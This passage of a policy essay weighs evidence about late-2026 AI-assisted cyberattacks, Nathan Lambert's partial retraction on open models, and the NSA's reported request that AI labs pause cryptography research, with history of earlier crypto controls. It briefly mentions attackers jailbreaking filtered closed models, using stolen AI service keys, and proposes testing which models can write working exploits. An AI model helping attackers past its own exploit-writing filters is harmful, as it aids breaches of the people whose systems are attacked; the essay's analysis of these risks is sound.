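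Segal's argument shows only that the attackers could have managed without AI. They might have used a model to write to employees or to study Binance's systems, and an investigator who sees only the victim's machines could easily miss that. The FBI's finding doesn't settle whether they used AI either, since North Korean hackers can use an American, Chinese or homemade model. On the public evidence, the theft is a poor example for either side of the argument over restrictions.

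### Late proof, or overdue repairs?

Security hawks can see the events of October as the harm they had predicted. Anthropic warned in April that models like Mythos Preview would spread to careless developers, with potentially severe consequences. An open-weight model almost as strong came out in late August, and two months later breach investigators were turning victims away.

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on August 25, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The timing of an increase in October therefore can't establish which of the three models was responsible, or whether criminals had become better at using older ones.

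The more hopeful interpretation is that defenders were clearing out flaws that had been there for years. The PHP case supports this well. Researchers with strong models found the flaws, told the maintainers, and helped them prepare a fix before any known breach. PHP's team had failed to act on the first signs for two years, until someone demonstrated a working attack. Without Calif's access to a capable model, the flaws would probably have remained until an attacker found them.

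That also supports access schemes that admit outside researchers, as Patch the Planet did, but it doesn't show that everyone needed the same model in August. The 71 days of secrecy gave a small team time to write a difficult fix, and an attacker with an equally good model could have used those days too.

But the hopeful interpretation explains the disclosures better than the break-ins. Defenders fixing PHP doesn't explain why Kroll had 72% more incidents than a year before. Some of that increase may be panic after the disclosures, but n0n had already listed more than 140 victims within about five weeks of starting in mid-September. Both repair and crime seem to have increased in October, and PHP2Shell is one of the few clear links between them.

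### What Lambert withdrew

In early October, Nathan Lambert claimed that releasing Mythos as an open model in April would have been fine. He partly retracted this on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a new period of instability.

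He kept most of the argument and said he largely stood by it, though he was nervous and not a cybersecurity expert. He still thought some predictions had been exaggerated, and quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". He found Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but wrote that so far it had affected only people who run large digital products.

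Lambert saw the strain on incident responders as a sign of "the system working", because more people were now trying to repair the internet. He pointed out that Epoch AI's attack on Firefox still required a criminal to get people to visit a page. He also discounted the Binance theft as evidence of new harm, since the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of thefts. He still believed that open models keep attackers and defenders in balance.

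This was a fair correction, but it leaves the main claim hard to test. Even the original version had predicted a clear increase in incidents, which it called an acceleration, not a step change in risk. A 60% rise at one company and a threefold rise at another could fit either description. Lambert drew his clearest line between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. European governments and Japanese banks had already taken their sites offline by then, though only briefly and by choice. Hospitals losing their systems to attackers with no previous expertise would be much stronger evidence against his claim.

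He was also writing a month before the Reuters survey, in which several companies reported that their incidents had risen by more than half. The survey makes his remark about the system working look optimistic. If a ransomware victim can't find anyone to investigate, the system is at least short of staff.

### Which models did the attackers use?

Investigators could tie the harm to open-weight models only with an attacker's files, or with records from a cloud company that rented the attacker chips to run such a model. Reports from this autumn that hackers used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks provide one such link.

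Developers of closed models could match the time and target of a break-in to requests in their own logs. In the thefts at Railway and LiteLLM, attackers took or tried to take keys to AI services. A stolen key lets a criminal use a closed model on someone else's account. This suggests demand for closed models, though a thief may only want to resell the key or avoid paying for ordinary work.

To show that neither kind of model mattered, investigators would have to trace an intrusion to something like a stolen password or a trusted supplier and find no sign that the attackers used AI. Ori Segal's argument about Binance partly meets this standard. The shipping companies' shared supplier explains how one group reached so many victims, but the group could still have used a model to sort through what it stole.

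The public accounts of October's main attacks rarely name a model. GreyNoise's decoys recorded which commands an intruder ran and from what address, but the same commands could come from a person, a jailbroken closed model or a private copy of an open one. Reports of "AI tools" don't help much to identify the model either, because a tool like ARTEX is software that directs a model, and such tools can often work with more than one. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike documented activity against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Even a campaign of that size provides little evidence for or against restrictions until someone knows which model the attackers had and how they got it.

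There is some indirect reason to suspect that the PHP attackers used open models. The filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models block exploit writing, so an attacker without a jailbreak or a stolen account would find an open model easier to use. Researchers could partly test this at little cost by giving GLM-5.3 and filtered closed models the October fixes and an ordinary test server, and asking each to produce a working attack. If only GLM-5.3 succeeded, its release would look much more important. If GLM-5.3 also failed, the successful attackers probably had a better model or more skill of their own.

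## The request to pause cryptography research

In the first week of December, the US government and several AI companies disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already asked the leading developers to stop looking for more.

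### What happened

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two sides had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

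In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's AI on such problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". On December 2, the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist future quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that there was no immediate, widespread threat.

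The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises this account and the one about Chen.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies announced no pause in the statement and argued that slowing legitimate research would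 not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A day later, two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA then disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

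OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when". His remark is hard to explain if there was no request. Some kind of pause probably took place, but its scope is unclear.

Reuters' sources also described longer-term rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and developers would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

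### What a cryptographic weakness is

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With a symmetric cipher, both sides share one secret key, which they have to exchange beforehand. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in the 1970s, uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026).

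The two keys are mathematically linked, so the system is safe only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. For example, the RSA cipher relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes.

A weakness in a cipher is a way to break it with less work than its designers thought necessary. Suppose a cipher has 2^128 possible keys and an attacker can test a trillion of them per second. Testing them all would take about ten billion billion years. A shortcut that made this a million times faster would still take ten trillion years, but one that cut the work to 2^64 steps would take only seven months. Cryptographers might call the cipher "broken" in either case.

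Neither the companies nor the government has said which systems the new findings affect, or how badly. The findings are separate from four papers that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation online.

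### Why this differs from holding back a model

Anthropic could cut off anyone who got into Mythos Preview without permission, but it can't stop people from using a mathematical method they have learned. The method might fit in a few pages, and anyone who stole those pages would no longer need the model that found it.

Replacing a cipher is also much slower than installing the PHP fix, which each website could do independently. Both ends of every connection have to support the new cipher, including old bank terminals and factory equipment that nobody has updated in years. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that military and intelligence systems may have to keep running for decades.

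*AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that government deadlines for switching to them run to 2035. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* reports that Google had called for the world to be ready by 2029. After the discoveries, OpenAI and Anthropic moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

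Even a completed switch doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. An NSA notice quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. If they learn a way to break the encryption in 2030, they may be able to read what a hospital sent in 2026. Keeping the method secret delays this, and some information will lose its value in the meantime, but medical records stay sensitive for a lifetime.

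### The case for secrecy

The main reason for secrecy is that switching to a new cipher is slow. Publishing a software flaw too early usually exposes people for days or weeks, while publishing an efficient attack on a common cipher could expose them for years. Even a hint can help an attacker, because a mathematician who knows an attack exists has good reason to keep looking for it.

This supports keeping the findings secret, but stopping the research requires a further argument. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and build on it. Nobody can steal an attack that researchers never develop. The fear is reasonable, because outsiders had already gained access to Mythos Preview.

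However, the NSA has a conflict of interest. It reads other countries' communications, and seeing new weaknesses first would give it time to exploit them before anyone could fix them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses the companies found. Only people with access to classified information can answer. In this case, though, the NSA told everyone to move to stronger encryption, which will presumably make its spying harder.

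### Goldwasser's answer

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for careful disclosure. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the companies' statement, she welcomed closer coordination between AI developers, security agencies and cryptographers. When a discovery threatens systems in use, people need time to assess it and prepare.

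But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If nobody is allowed to try, the lack of known attacks is little evidence that the cipher is secure. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

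Two of the companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports the last point. A pause could still delay a foreign competitor that would otherwise have stolen the results, and even a year's delay would help while people are replacing their ciphers. Goldwasser's argument is stronger for research on the replacement ciphers.

In July, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no production system, so the company could publish it. HAWK was still only a candidate for standardisation. Dropping it at that stage would cause little disruption, whereas replacing it after a billion devices had adopted it would take years.

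Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, concluded that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break ciphers. He hoped that AI would give people real confidence in the new methods before they finished adopting them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Research on the new ciphers shows whether engineers are moving to something safe, while further attacks on the old ones would mostly show that they should hurry, which the NSA has already told them. The pause would stop the more useful research if it covers both kinds, but it isn't publicly known whether it does.

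Green's post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), also explains that some attacks can be much harder to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours that it works. A subtler speed-up may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to check that the proof is about the right claim. When findings are kept secret, only the few people who have seen them can do this checking.

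### Other responses

Most experts who commented publicly agreed that people should switch faster, even where they disagreed about the danger. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson saw no immediate threat but thought the AI results were too important to dismiss. Soghoian reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Hurst and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda read the same NSA advisory but reached different conclusions about which ciphers were at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda still agreed with Hurst that organisations should move sooner than they had planned.

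Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected to the secrecy as well as the pause. He thinks frightened organisations may rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and take down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. More public detail would help hospitals and banks decide which systems to replace first, but it would also help attackers decide where to look.

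The pause has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Another source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Industry leaders and independent experts warned that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

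### The NSA and academic papers, 1977 to 1981

The NSA has tried to slow the spread of cryptographic research before. In 1977, Diffie and Hellman's new public-key idea was attracting academics to a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. That July, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, warning that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. The agency said that Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that the students would not risk prosecution. RSA's inventors stopped mailing copies of their report for several months.

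In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, then withdrew them within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, next sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Researchers would remain free to ignore the agency's advice.

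Some researchers complied, but the practice faded as the field grew. It caused them some delay and anxiety but stopped little work. The NSA had feared that foreign governments would adopt stronger ciphers and learn how vulnerable their old ones were. Some probably did, but outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the agency lost. The public gained the encryption that later made online shopping and banking possible.

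### The export controls of the 1990s

The later controls did more damage. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about one second. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in about eight days, using computers he could use at work.

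American companies therefore had to sell foreigners a weaker product or make two versions, while foreign competitors could advertise stronger encryption. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, but never charged him. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and courts held that its source code was protected speech. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, when strong encryption was already available worldwide.

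Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's, still accepted the old export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

Officials had feared that criminals and spies would use encryption the government couldn't break. Many now do, and police often complain about locked phones and encrypted messages. But for about a decade after 2000, the US courts' annual wiretap reports recorded almost no cases in which encryption kept investigators from reading what they had intercepted. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

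### How far the comparison holds

Critics of AI restrictions often cite the 1990s export controls on cryptography, as Joshua Saxe did over the June export order. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because those controls kept protection from people who needed it, such as banks abroad that were less safe with only 40-bit keys. Withholding an attack doesn't weaken anybody's encryption, and this time the NSA is urging people to use stronger ciphers.

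The proposed rules are closer to the 1990s controls, because they would also restrict people who test new ciphers. They go further than the 1981 review, which was voluntary and concerned what researchers published. Under the proposed rules, researchers would need a security clearance to do the research at all.

Enforcing a pause is easier now than it was in 1977, at least for a while. A graduate student could do this work then with pencil and paper, but the recent discoveries came from unreleased models that only a few companies have. The government can easily contact those companies, but it doesn't have the same control over Chinese developers. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

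Two past cases give some idea of how long mathematics can be kept secret. A mathematician at Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT researchers who published it. IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974. They strengthened their own cipher against it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. Secrecy protected older systems for about 16 years, but other designers built new ciphers that were vulnerable to the attack.

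Sixteen years would be plenty of time to replace the world's weak ciphers, and four might be enough for the most important ones, but AI could make the wait much shorter. The companies were already discussing their progress with the government in the summer, so if foreign models are seven months behind, those models could reach the same ability early in 2027. That is before OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own encryption, and years before most governments do. A general lag between models can't predict when someone will make a particular discovery, but a plan that relies on several years of secrecy would need much better evidence than anyone has published.
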